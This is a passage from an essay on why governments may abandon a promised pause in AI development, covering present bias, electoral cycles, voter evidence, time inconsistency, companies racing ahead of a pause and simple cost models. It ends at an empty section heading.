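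Pairs were therefore somewhat more present-biased than individuals, but these individuals were already biased. The more present-biased member had more influence on the pair's decision, which suggests that one present-biased colleague can sway a group. Pairs whose members differed more in their discount factors were also more biased, which fits Jackson and Yariv's explanation. Earlier studies that used money, or groups such as married couples, had found the opposite. Random pairs are a better test than couples, who may have chosen each other partly for similar habits, but a pair of health workers is still very different from a cabinet.

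### How the risk of losing office produces present bias

A party whose members all agree can still be present-biased if it might lose power. *A Theory of Government Procrastination* (Furusawa and Lai, 2013) models two parties that discount the future exactly as citizens do but care more about what happens while they are in office. Suppose a party values a public benefit at 1 if it is in office when the benefit arrives and at θ otherwise, and has probability p of holding office in any future period.

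A benefit t periods ahead is then worth 1 with probability p and θ with probability 1 − p. On average that is p + (1 − p)θ, which ordinary discounting multiplies by δ^t. A benefit today has a weight of 1, because the party knows that it is in office now. This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with

β = p + (1 − p)θ.

If p is 0.5 and θ is 0.4, β is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The bias disappears if the party is certain to stay in power (p = 1) or cares equally about the benefit in opposition (θ = 1). If incumbents have an electoral advantage, the party's chance of being in office falls gradually, and so does its discount rate.

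In Furusawa and Lai's model, both parties may want the same policy and still leave it to each other. The parties carry out cheap policies immediately and never carry out very expensive ones. When the cost is in between, each party acts only if it expects the other not to.

This idea grew out of research on public debt. *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) summarises two influential models, by Persson and Svensson (1989) and by Alesina and Tabellini (1990), in which a government borrows to constrain a successor with different priorities. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, the budget balances if the same median voter decides in both periods, and debt grows as polarisation increases. *Rising Government Debt* (Yared, 2019) lists polarisation, electoral uncertainty and ageing populations as possible reasons for the long rise in rich countries' debts.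 The debt models need parties that disagree about policy, while the later models that produce β need only a party that prefers good things to happen during its own term.

That assumption does not fit an AI catastrophe, which would harm politicians and their families whether or not they were in office, so θ is close to 1 for this kind of harm. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, offer a version that fits better. In their model of pollution, money is worth more to a party in office, but environmental damage matters equally to a party in or out of office. In the case of AI, a pause would mean less tax revenue for the governing party, less credit for growth and more blame for a slowdown, all of which matter much less to a party in opposition.

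The table compares the two versions, with β at 0.7, δ at 0.95 and a pause that costs 10. The figures leave out discounting up to the start date because it affects the cost and the benefit equally.

| What matters less to a party out of office | Benefit a year after the pause | Cost and benefit seen in advance | Cost and benefit on the day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cost and the benefit | 14 | 7.0 and 9.3 | 10 and 9.3 | Promises, then refuses |
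| Only the cost | 14 | 7.0 and 13.3 | 10 and 13.3 | Promises and pauses |
| Only the cost | 10 | 7.0 and 9.5 | 10 and 9.5 | Promises, then refuses |

When only the cost of a pause depends on who is in office, the governing party expects a future pause to cost it little, because the other party may be in power by then. It will still pause if the danger is great enough, and it breaks its promise only when the cost to itself exceeds the discounted benefit. Breaking the promise may still be bad for the public. Harstad and Kessler note that the extra value of money in office can measure corruption, in which case the pause costs the public less than it costs the party.

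Turnover therefore does little to explain why a government would refuse to prevent a disaster it considers likely. It better explains why governments break promises about smaller or less certain harms, particularly if voters reward growth and blame whoever is in office for a slowdown.

### Caring too little about later generations

Harstad and Kessler mention another source of present bias, which goes back to Phelps and Pollak. Suppose each generation gives its own welfare a weight of 1 and that of every later generation a weight of 0.6. It will refuse to give up 10 units of welfare so that its children gain 15, because it values their gain at only 9. But it would like its children to make the same sacrifice for its grandchildren, since it values the children's loss at 6 and the grandchildren's gain at 9. When the children grow up, they refuse for the same reason their parents did.

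This has little bearing on a pause promised three years ahead, because the population will be almost the same. It matters more for promises to slow AI for the sake of people not yet born. Pakhnin describes a possible answer from Feng and Ke, who require a planner to defer only to preferences shared by every member of every generation, including future ones. The planner can then use one constant discount factor without ignoring anybody, provided the planner is more patient than the least patient member.

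### When governments undo their voters' commitments

Voters may be present-biased themselves, and Bisin and colleagues show how elections can make this worse. In their model, voters know they will be tempted to overspend, so they lock away some of their savings. Candidates who care only about winning then offer them cash, which the government borrows and later recovers through taxes.

Suppose each voter has 30 units to spend over two periods, a β of 0.5, no other discounting and logarithmic utility, so that each extra unit is worth less the more they spend. In advance, they want to spend 15 in each period, so they lock away 15 for the second. When the first period arrives, they would rather spend 20 now and 10 later. A candidate who offers them 5 units of borrowed money then wins, which undoes the commitment.

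Voters who foresee this can lock away more. If the law caps government borrowing at 5 per person, they lock away 20, keep 10 and receive another 5 from the government. They then spend 15 in each period, as they had planned. If the cap is 20, locking away all 30 does not help, because the government will borrow the 20 they want to spend and give it to them. Nobody has a reason to lock away less, since one person's savings do not affect how much the government borrows. Bisin and colleagues conclude that voters can be better off without a way to lock up their savings, and that their model provides a new reason for balanced-budget rules.

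A deferred pause could fail in the same way. Voters might sincerely support a law that imposes one in 2029, then elect a candidate who offers to repeal it once the losses from the pause are close. A constitutional rule would be harder to repeal, but a government might still break it. *Public debt rule breaking by time-inconsistent voters* (Arawatari and Ono, 2020) extends the model to let countries break their debt rules at an extra cost, and finds that countries with a strong present bias break them anyway.

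## How elections shorten governments' horizons

Elections can favour the present even when voters are not present-biased. Voters judge a government by what they can see before polling day. A tax cut or a year of fast growth is visible by then, and so are the losses from a pause in AI development. But voters cannot see a catastrophe that the pause prevented, or easily tell it from one that was never going to happen. A government that wants to stay in office therefore has reason to choose policies whose benefits show before the election and whose drawbacks show afterwards. This short horizon comes from trying to win the election, whereas in Furusawa and Lai's model it comes from the chance of losing.

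### Booms and budgets before an election

William Nordhaus gave the best-known account of how elections shorten governments' horizons in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975). In his model, voters judge a government by recent unemployment and inflation, and gradually forget earlier years. Stimulating the economy lowers unemployment quickly, while the resulting inflation takes longer to build up, so the government stimulates before an election. Just afterwards, it brings inflation down by letting unemployment rise, because voters then have the most time to forget the unemployment before they vote again.

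By the same reasoning, a government would rather impose a pause early in its term than late. Suppose voters give each year of a four-year term half the weight of the year after it. A loss of 10 units in the last year then counts for 10 on polling day, while the same loss in the first year counts for only 1.25. The halt promised for December 2029 would suit a government elected in late 2028 but would be very awkward for one facing an election in early 2030.

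Economists objected that voters who had seen a few of these cycles should expect the next one. Kenneth Rogoff's *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (1990) keeps the cycle but makes the voters rational. They want a competent government, but they learn how competent it is only after a delay. A competent government needs less money to provide the same services, so it can cut taxes or raise visible spending before an election more easily than an incompetent one. It does this to show its competence, and funds it by cutting investment that voters will notice only later. Voters who understood the cycle would not stop it, because it does not depend on fooling them. It would disappear only if they could see the government's competence immediately, since the government would then have nothing to prove. Spending on AI safety research or inspectors would be an obvious candidate for such cuts.

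The evidence for these cycles is mixed. Allan Drazen reviewed the first 25 years of research after Nordhaus and thought the evidence was weak that governments deliberately engineer booms, but stronger that they change taxes and spending before elections. In a 2005 study of 68 democracies, Adi Brender and Drazen found that deficits rose before elections mainly in new democracies, with little sign of a rise in established ones. Governments evidently have limited control over the timing of growth, and experienced voters may not reward a burst of borrowing. But a government can delay an AI pause until after an election by doing nothing, which requires no control over the economy.

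### Voters reward relief but not preparedness

Natural disasters offer a more direct test of whether voters reward prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and contingency plans for earthquakes. They examined whether the president's party did better in a county after the federal government spent more there, allowing for the county's usual leanings, the national swing and the damage from disasters.

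Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, and on average it took about $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Federal spending also favored relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by comparing disaster damage with the preparedness money that counties had received over the previous two election cycles. They estimated that 1 per cent more preparedness spending, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage by 0.105 per cent, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single election cycle. Including later years, they estimated a total saving of about $15 per dollar, assuming 4 per cent interest and defences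 that lose 6 per cent of their value a year.

These figures are imprecise, and the standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle. As Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, the next project might also save less than the average one if governments had already chosen the most urgent projects. Still, preparedness seems to have saved more than it cost within one cycle, and voters did not reward it.

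Healy and Malhotra called these voters myopic, but their own tests suggest that voters were instead responding to whether individuals received money. Only payments to individuals won votes. Voters ignored relief that went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris. They also ignored preparedness projects, even when a government started and finished them within one term, so confusion over who deserved the credit was probably not the problem. Healy and Malhotra also found that spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. This is weaker evidence against shortsightedness, because it measures how far back voters remember, not how far ahead they look.

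A pause in AI development would pay nobody directly, so on this evidence it would win few votes, even from patient people. Compensation for workers replaced by AI would probably win many more, as would emergency payments after an AI-enabled cyberattack. If a government can win votes by paying people after an attack, it has less reason to prevent one.

### Impatience or doubt

Voters may refuse to pay now for a later benefit because they are impatient or because they doubt it will arrive. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, found that this doubt explained much of the refusal and found little evidence of impatience.

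An earlier paper by the pair, *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), describes an online survey of 1,067 American adults. Respondents read about a plan to rescue Social Security, the public pension programme, through a modest tax rise and benefit cut now that would avoid much larger ones later. Some read that the larger ones would otherwise come in 5 years, some in 10 and some in 40.

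On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 higher when the problem was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. About half of that drop came between 5 and 10 years, although the rest, between 10 and 40 years, was not statistically significant. A steep early drop followed by a slow decline could reflect either hyperbolic discounting or a hazard of unknown size, as in the example of the rival state. Here the hazard is that politicians will spend the money on something else.

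The delay strongly affected support for the plan among people who did not trust the government to use resources wisely, but made little difference among those who did. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) adds that the effect of timing shrank when people read that the reform would be easy to carry out.

The survey is inconclusive, partly because Jacobs and Matthews could not assign trust at random, and trusting people may simply have been more patient. The reassurance also raised people's estimates of whether the reform would work by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

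Their later experiments avoid the first problem by randomly varying who would carry out a policy. In *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, Jacobs and Matthews (2015) report that support for a higher petrol tax to repair roads and bridges was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers, rather than Congress, would manage the work. Setting the money aside in a dedicated fund also raised support for various public investments, but handing budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials had little effect. The published version, *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), names time inconsistency as one reason for voters' uncertainty, which suggests that ordinary voters have noticed the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

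If the main obstacle is voters' doubt that a policy will last, a weak commitment gives them little reason to support the government in imposing losses on them. Ministers then have another reason to drop the policy. A deferred pause avoids this problem at first because voters lose nothing until it starts. On the start date, however, the losses are certain, and voters still have to trust the government to maintain the pause long enough to be useful.

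### Are politicians more short-sighted than voters?

The theory of electoral short-termism usually assumes that politicians respond to voters' failings in a calculating way. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested politicians' own decision-making by giving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same hypothetical decisions as ordinary citizens.

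One decision was whether to build a community centre in six months with $10 million or to wait two years for a larger sum. The study's supporting materials show that politicians needed an average of $14.3 million to wait and citizens $14.6 million, a difference that could be due to chance. Mentioning an election did not significantly change either group's answers. Both groups were very impatient, since these sums amount to a return of more than 25 per cent a year. However, the averages exclude people who gave inconsistent answers, including half of the citizens. The task also could not detect present bias, because both dates were in the future.

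Politicians and citizens differed more over a failing project. They read that a government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and had so far failed to recover $50 million of it in some versions, or $200 million in others. Officials wanted another $100 million, which they said would allow them to recover everything. Among the politicians, 84 per cent supported spending the extra money, compared with 71 per cent of the citizens.

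Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as politicians being more inclined to escalate a commitment after sinking money into it. But neither group was more willing to continue when the shortfall was larger; if anything, the politicians were slightly less willing. The politicians may instead have had more faith in the officials' forecast. In either case, a cabinet might continue a struggling programme for longer than its voters would, whether the programme was a national AI project or a pause that had started to look like a mistake.

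Elected officials can also choose a long-term benefit that requires voters to put up with disruption. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, surveyed more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians over three years. The politicians had to choose between repairing a failing bridge, which would keep it open for another 10 years, and spending five years building a new one that would last at least 60.

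Most of the politicians surveyed chose the new bridge in every year of the survey. Support for it was 12 percentage points lower after the researchers rewrote the question to make the traffic disruption worse and more vivid. Politicians who thought that voters focus on the short term were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought the opposite. The nearness of the next election had no detectable effect.

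This is some evidence against the idea that an approaching election makes politicians short-sighted, but the case favours long-term choices, because Canadian local politicians who stand again usually win and voters can see a new bridge. The link between politicians' choices and their beliefs about voters is also hard to interpret, because politicians who prefer long-term policies may assume that voters share their outlook. If the beliefs do drive the choices, however, a government could neglect the future because it has underestimated how much its voters care about it. In the survey, 48 per cent of the politicians leaned towards thinking that voters focus on the short term and 35 per cent leaned the other way.

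### American voters want more caution than their government

American voters seem to be more cautious about AI than the people who govern them. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a national poll from that September. In the poll, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent that the pace was about right and 8 per cent that it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

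About 8 in 10 respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that voters' impatience explains weak AI policy. If it did, most voters should have been content with the pace of development or wanted it faster.

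A likelier explanation is that few people choose a candidate based on AI policy, even if they want slower AI. Few people in the poll thought either party was better at handling AI, so even those who cared most had no obvious party to vote for.

AI featured in the campaigns for the November 2026 midterm elections. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centres had taken a prominent role in major races. But residents can see a data centre before polling day, unlike a dangerous training run.

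Organised interests could also explain the gap. AI companies monitor the rules that affect them every day, while most voters rarely think about those rules, so steady lobbying might outweigh a large but inattentive majority.

Legislators may also disagree with their voters. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators' ideology appears to drive their votes much more than the fear of losing their seats does. Elections usually select someone who broadly shares the district's outlook, but that person then mostly follows their own views. A legislator who dislikes regulation in general could therefore oppose limits on AI that most of the district supports.

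The poll does not fully rule out impatience among voters. People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. In the Social Security survey, support fell when respondents were asked about their willingness to pay, and most people in the AI poll also thought economic growth highly important. Some voters may sincerely want a pause while it is distant and then punish the government that imposes it, as present bias would predict.

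Others may want something different from a pause. A Minnesota truck driver in the AP story was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and a halt to training frontier models might do little for him.

A more informative poll would describe the losses from a pause, then ask some people about a pause starting next month and others about the same pause starting in three years. If support were much lower for the earlier date, voters would probably turn against a promised pause as it approached. Until someone runs such a poll, voters' impatience looks like a weak explanation of why the government has done so little, though impatience could still end a pause once it began.

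### Long-term policies that democracies have adopted

Democracies do sometimes accept losses now for later benefits. Alan Jacobs's 2011 book *Governing for the Long Term* is about such policies. As Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas summarise it, theories that assume extreme short-term bias cannot easily explain why governments choose long-term investments with unappealing immediate costs. Jacobs (2016), in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, adds that democratic governments differ substantially in how willing they are to make such investments. Differences in national patience probably don't fully explain this, because patience varies mostly between people in the same country, so institutions probably matter too.

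Like the reform in Jacobs and Matthews's survey, the Social Security reforms that Congress passed in 1977 and 1983 imposed immediate sacrifices to protect later pensions. The 1983 law also raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but the increase did not start until about two decades later. Jacobs and Matthews cite research that treats such delays as a way to avoid blame. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both scheduled their deepest pension cuts to begin more than a decade after the laws passed.

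The American increase went ahead on schedule, which makes it an encouraging precedent for a deferred pause. It was already law, so a later Congress would have had to vote to stop it, and the politicians who passed it did not have to take the political risk again when the date came.

The comparison has limits. In 1983 the pension fund was within months of being unable to pay full benefits on time, so Congress was responding to an immediate crisis as well as a distant one. The pension age also rose by only two months for each birth year, so no large group suddenly lost a lot on a single day. A pause in training would affect a few companies all at once, and they would know the date years in advance and could use that time to try to get the law repealed.

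## Why a later government may break the promise without any bias

Companies that know the date of a pause years in advance can escape it without getting the law repealed. They can stay so unprepared that, when the date comes, even a patient, well-meaning and united government with no election worries decides against the pause. It breaks its promise because the companies have already acted on what they expected it to do, and this has changed which decision is best.

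### Levees and surprise inflation

The flood-plain example from Kydland and Prescott shows how this happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that living on the plain is worth $20,000 more to a family than living elsewhere, a flood would do $100,000 of damage to each house, and levees for the whole plain cost $30 million. A family that builds alone gets no levees, because the government will not spend $30 million to protect one house. But if 1,000 families build, the levees prevent $100 million of damage, and the government is right to pay for them. The families gain $20 million in total and taxpayers lose $30 million, so the country is $10 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

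The government can announce beforehand that it will never build levees, but families know it will build them once there are enough houses on the flood plain. Each family only has to expect that enough others will build there. When ministers later decide on the levees, they consider all the future effects of their decision, but they have no reason to consider that families built because they expected levees. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the problem.

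Governments do keep some promises of this kind. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, but Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously propose abolishing patents on those grounds. A similar temptation could arise with AI safety if a government promised that the first company to solve a safety problem could resume training before its rivals. Once the solution exists, the government would rather have every company use it immediately, and a company that foresees this has less reason to look for a solution.

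Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation, and Barro and Gordon developed it further in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983, reprinted in 2019). In these models, unemployment falls below its usual rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose each percentage point of surprise inflation is worth 4 units to the government, and the harm from inflation equals the square of its rate, so 2 per cent inflation does 4 units of harm.

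- If people expect no inflation, a government that keeps its word scores 0. One that produces 2 per cent gains 8 units from the surprise and loses 4, so it scores 4.
- People see this coming and expect 2 per cent. Producing 2 per cent is then no surprise and scores −4. Producing none would raise unemployment and score −8, so the government produces 2 per cent.

The country gets inflation without any fall in unemployment. A government that had to keep inflation at zero would have scored 0, which is one argument for independent central banks.

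Reputation can partly replace a binding rule. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), Barro and Gordon consider a government that people stop trusting if it breaks its word. If the distrust lasts for one period in the example, breaking a promise of zero inflation gains 4 units now and loses 4 next period, so any government that discounts the future at all will break the promise. But a government with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep a promise of about 0.1 per cent inflation, because it would gain less from a surprise. With a factor of 0.5, the lowest promise it would keep is about 0.7 per cent. Patience therefore helps more when the government has to be believed repeatedly, as with pacing, than with one large halt, unless breaking the promise to halt would also make companies doubt the government's other rules.

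### Why companies may not prepare for a pause

In the original example, a halt in December 2029 caused a loss of 100 units and had a safety benefit worth 108 on the day. Ministers gave three years' notice so that companies could prepare, perhaps by building products that did not depend on a better model every few months. Suppose the loss is 100 only if most companies have prepared, and 150 otherwise.

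If companies expect the halt, they prepare, and the government goes ahead because 108 is more than 100. If they expect the government to back down, they do not prepare, and it backs down because 108 is less than 150. Either expectation proves correct. A company that prepares alone spends money on a halt that does not happen.

The ministers of 2026 would like to bind the government of 2029 to halt companies even if they are unprepared, because the certainty of a halt would make the companies prepare. But if the companies were still unprepared in 2029, the same ministers would want to be free to drop the halt, even though they discount the future at a steady rate throughout.

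### Racing ahead of an announced pause

Advance notice of a pause also gives companies time to train more powerful models before it begins. Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy, known as the green paradox. In *Fossil Fuel Extraction and Climate Policy*, Österle (2012) credits Hans-Werner Sinn with showing in 2008 that rising taxes on fossil fuels can make their owners extract more in the near term. *An Introduction to the Green Paradox* (Jensen, Mohlin and colleagues, 2015) explains that a future climate policy reduces what producers can earn by selling later, so they sell more now.

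This does not necessarily make the policy harmful. The review *Global warming and the green paradox* distinguishes a weak form, in which owners extract fuel faster, from a strong form, in which total environmental damage also rises. The policy may leave more fuel in the ground permanently, which can offset the harm from faster extraction. Similarly, a pause in AI development would be worth more if it prevented some dangerous models from ever being trained than if it only changed when companies trained them.

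The evidence from fossil fuels is mixed. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (2024) finds that oil futures fell on days when a prediction market showed higher odds of passing for the Waxman-Markey bill, an American climate bill debated in 2009 and 2010. Under the theory, prices fall if producers bring sales forward. But Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023) estimate that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5 per cent between 2015 and 2019, because the companies expected lower demand. Schneider, in *Climate policy, resource owners’ anticipations and the green paradox*, calls the recent evidence conflicting but argues that planners cannot ignore producers' anticipation.

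Both results can be right, because a company can pump existing wells faster while it drills fewer new ones. An AI company might build fewer data centres, which take years to pay off, while using its existing chips for one last large training run before a pause. That run would be especially attractive if the pause banned new training but let companies keep selling old models, since no better model could replace the last one until the pause ended.

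The comparison with oil is inexact because a barrel sold today cannot be sold later, whereas an AI company has no fixed stock of models to use up. Leading companies also train new models quickly already, so they may have little room to speed up. But if they did speed up, the government of 2029 might find that part of the harm the halt was meant to prevent had already happened. With a third of the benefit gone, the halt would be worth 72 units on the day and still cost 100, even if every company had prepared for it.

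Shorter notice would reduce the rush but leave less time to prepare. A government could give long notice without rewarding the rush by limiting the size of training runs from the day of the announcement.

### When a threat costs too much to carry out

Governments may promise to halt only those companies that miss a safety standard. This threat is credible against one company but may not be if they all miss the standard. Suppose there are five companies, and each one's unsafe model would do 15 units of expected harm. Halting one company causes a loss of 5 units because its customers can switch to the other four, so the government halts it. Halting all five causes a loss of 100 units because customers have nowhere to go. That is more than the 75 units of harm expected from the five models, so the government gives all the companies more time.

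A company that expects the others to miss the standard therefore has less reason to meet it. The companies do not have to conspire, since a hard test or an early deadline could have the same effect. A government could respond by halting the company with the worst result first, however many had failed, so that no company would be safe just because the others had failed too.

Bank regulators face a related problem. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, describe supervisors who say they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5 per cent of its assets, but could keep it open to avoid the cost of closure. Banks that expect leniency are more likely to let their capital fall. Until 1991, American supervisors had almost complete discretion over closures. A law passed that year requires them to act once capital falls below set thresholds, though they keep their discretion above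 them.

A threat can also fail because the model that crosses the danger threshold is the most valuable one yet. Suppose companies have a 50 per cent chance of producing an unsafe model if they expect no halt, but only 10 per cent if they are certain of one. The model would do 90 units of expected harm, and halting it would lose 100 units of value.

- A government bound by law to halt it expects to lose 10 units, which is 10 per cent of 100.
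- A government free to decide on the day would not halt it. Companies know this, so the government expects to lose 45 units, which is 50 per cent of 90.

Judged in advance, the law is much better because it makes companies more careful. But once an unsafe model exists, it is too late for that, and halting the model causes a loss 10 units larger than leaving it alone. If the model were less valuable and halting it caused a loss of only 40, the government's threat to halt it would be believable without a law.

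A model's value alone does not make a promise to pause time-inconsistent. If a government without present bias wanted the pause after accounting for that value, it would still want it when the time came. It would back out only if the promise had also served to influence companies beforehand, or if the model proved more valuable than expected, which is new information. A present-biased government might back out without either of these reasons, if the model's value put the loss from pausing within the range that causes a preference reversal.

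### Rivalry is a separate problem

A government might also abandon a pause because China, or another rival, keeps training. This coordination problem can arise even for a government that would carry out all its plans if it were acting alone. A useful test is whether the government would still back out if its rival had verifiably stopped. If it would, the cause is something else, perhaps unprepared companies or present bias.

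A law that binds one government can solve its time inconsistency, but it may let a rival take the lead. A commitment that depends on the rival's behaviour helps with that problem. For example, Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows how consistent companies can end up racing. In its model, a company discovers only after a delay that its rival has broken an agreement to pace. Racing by both companies is always a possible equilibrium, however short the delay, and pacing is sustainable only under certain conditions. If pacing means going at half speed and cheating takes six months to detect, the cheat gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. The other company can then race too, but it does not win back the lead. The paper concludes that companies can benefit from committing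 to reveal their internal progress before they deploy a model.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) finds that states can more easily sustain a mutual pause on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side is sure that the race can be won. If both are confident that it can be built and neither fears a catastrophe enough to stop, the leader expects to win and the state behind grows desperate.

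An agreement can also become harder to keep even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader. At the start of a mutual pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years of compliance it would need less than six. The follower would then be a greater threat, though an observer might think the leader's resolve was weakening. Since both sides can foresee this, a consistent government would ask at the outset for inspections that become more frequent over time.

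Some promises are broken because no government could have kept them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a regulator that wants to keep risk below a ceiling at every date and to delay no milestone by more than a set number of months, in case a rival overtakes. The regulator can guarantee both only by assuming that safety research is productive enough to make them compatible. If the research turns out to be slower, the regulator may have to break one promise to keep the other.

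Rivalry and time inconsistency can still occur together. For example, a government may promise a halt to get its rival to stop first, then break the promise to keep its lead.

### Whether to pause now or later

People who favour a pause disagree about whether to start it as soon as possible or wait until AI is more capable. In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), Katja Grace lists four reasons she often hears for waiting. Today's models are not dangerous yet. A later pause would give safety researchers better models to work with. Political will may run out after one short pause. The public may turn against AI safety if the pause does economic damage and the feared danger does not appear.

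In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman made a fuller case for waiting. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can improve itself, so having six months instead of two for certain safety work at that stage could make a huge difference. He also thinks that clear evidence of such powerful AI would create more political momentum, and that an early voluntary pause might use up the chance of a later one.

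In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also favours moving quickly at first, then pausing briefly before full deployment, under many of the assumptions he tests. His models count only people who are already alive, and weigh the risk of catastrophe against the lives that advanced medicine could save. They calculate the best time to pause, but someone would still have to pause then, when the rewards of continuing would be greatest.

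Grace replies that nobody can "pause on a dime", because stopping takes time and AI will keep becoming more dangerous meanwhile. She thinks a first pause would greatly raise the chance of a second, partly because many people now doubt that a pause is possible. It might also energise a public that dislikes AI but feels powerless over it. She also argues that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, and that by the time people are confident, it will be very late to begin a pause.

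Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that AI able to speed up safety research will also speed up research into more powerful AI. It will probably be better at research into more powerful AI, because progress there is easier to measure. If such AI lets one person do work that used to need a team of experts, a pause will also be harder to enforce. But Dickens acknowledges that job losses could create enough political will to outweigh the economic temptation to continue developing AI.

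Another argument for pausing now is that no later date is a Schelling point, an obvious choice for everyone to agree on. But a leading company could create one by publicly offering to stop all its training runs by a certain day if its main rival did too. An immediate pause also needs a date, because companies cannot shut down every training run the moment they agree to pause.

The table shows which of these arguments depend on time inconsistency.

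| Argument | Would it apply to a government that always carries out its plans? |
|---|---|
| Wait: better models will help safety research | Yes, if the most useful research needs those models |
| Wait: political will is limited | Yes, if a first pause uses up support instead of building it |
| Wait: an early pause could cause a backlash | Yes, if voters conclude that the danger was exaggerated |
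| Wait: models are not dangerous yet | Yes, if the government can recognise danger in time |
| Now: stopping takes time | Yes, but it could allow for the delay by starting earlier |
| Now: a first pause makes a second easier | Partly: practice helps any government, but having paused before also makes its next promise more believable |
| Now: no later date stands out | Partly: rivals need a shared date, but a reluctant government could also use the lack of one to keep postponing |
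| Now: more valuable AI will be harder to stop | Mostly not, because it would have allowed for that value in advance |
| Now: enforcement will become harder | Yes |

The arguments for waiting do not depend on time inconsistency, but they assume that the later pause will happen. If it never does, researchers lose the benefit of having better models during it. Anyone who argues for waiting therefore has to explain both why a later pause would be more useful and why the later government would keep its promise.

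The arguments for pausing now also have weak points. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, notes that most people thought a six-month pause would be useless because companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big training run. Practice at pausing may not help much either. Governments learned from pandemic lockdowns how to impose restrictions quickly, but the lockdowns may also have made voters less willing to accept restrictions again.

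The most important disagreement is probably over whether one pause makes the next more likely, and there is little evidence either way. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has thought of political will as limited, accepts that a pause today might make a later one more likely. He also supports efforts to get closer to a pause now, because one may be needed within two years. A reader who replied to Grace thought the best time for a pause was more than a year away, but that it was still urgent to plan how to verify one. Such preparation would make a later pause quicker to impose and easier to check, and companies that saw it happening would have more reason to prepare themselves.

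## How sunk investment changes what a later government will choose

A company can make a pause cheaper by spending three years preparing for it. If it spends those years building data centres and signing long contracts instead, a pause becomes more expensive, and the government of 2029 has to make its decision after the data centres are built and the contracts are signed.

Money already spent should not affect a later government's decision about whether to impose a pause. If a company has put $10 billion into a data centre that it cannot sell, that money is gone with or without a pause. But a pause would also cut off the data centre's future income and its workers' future wages, and might leave the company unable to repay its lenders. A minister who says that a pause would "waste" the investment is mistaken if they mean the $10 billion, but has a sound point if they mean these future losses.

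### A small model of the cost of pausing

Suppose a government pauses AI development if the harm it expects to avoid, D, is greater than the cost of the pause, c₀ + kK. K is the installed capital that depends on continued training, and k is the loss a pause causes for each unit of it. c₀ is the part of the cost that doesn't depend on how much has been built, such as inspections. Take D = 12, c₀ = 4 and k = 1.

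- If K is 6, the pause costs 10 and the government goes ahead.
- If K is 10, the pause costs 14 and the government refuses.

Once K reaches 8, the later government refuses to pause, although the danger is the same and nobody has become less patient. Given what companies have built by then, refusing is the correct choice, because a pause would lose 14 units to avoid losing 12.

Neither growing capital nor a valuable model makes a promise time-inconsistent by itself. A government that discounted at a constant rate and foresaw that K would be 10 would not have promised the pause unless it wanted to influence companies.

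Present bias adds a range of K values in which the government breaks its promise to pause even though it predicted K correctly. Let D be the harm after ordinary discounting, and let β be 0.75. In advance, the government wants the pause whenever K is below 8. When the time comes, it counts the harm as only 9, so it pauses only if K is below 5 and breaks its promise if K is between 5 and 8.

A sophisticated government in 2026 can influence how much the government of 2029 would have to give up to pause, though it cannot make the decision for it. If it expects K to be 6, it could get its pause by persuading companies to build a little over one unit less. A monitoring system that reduced k from 1 to 0.8 would also be enough, because the 2029 government would then have to give up 8.8 to pause.

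### Investing to change a successor's decision

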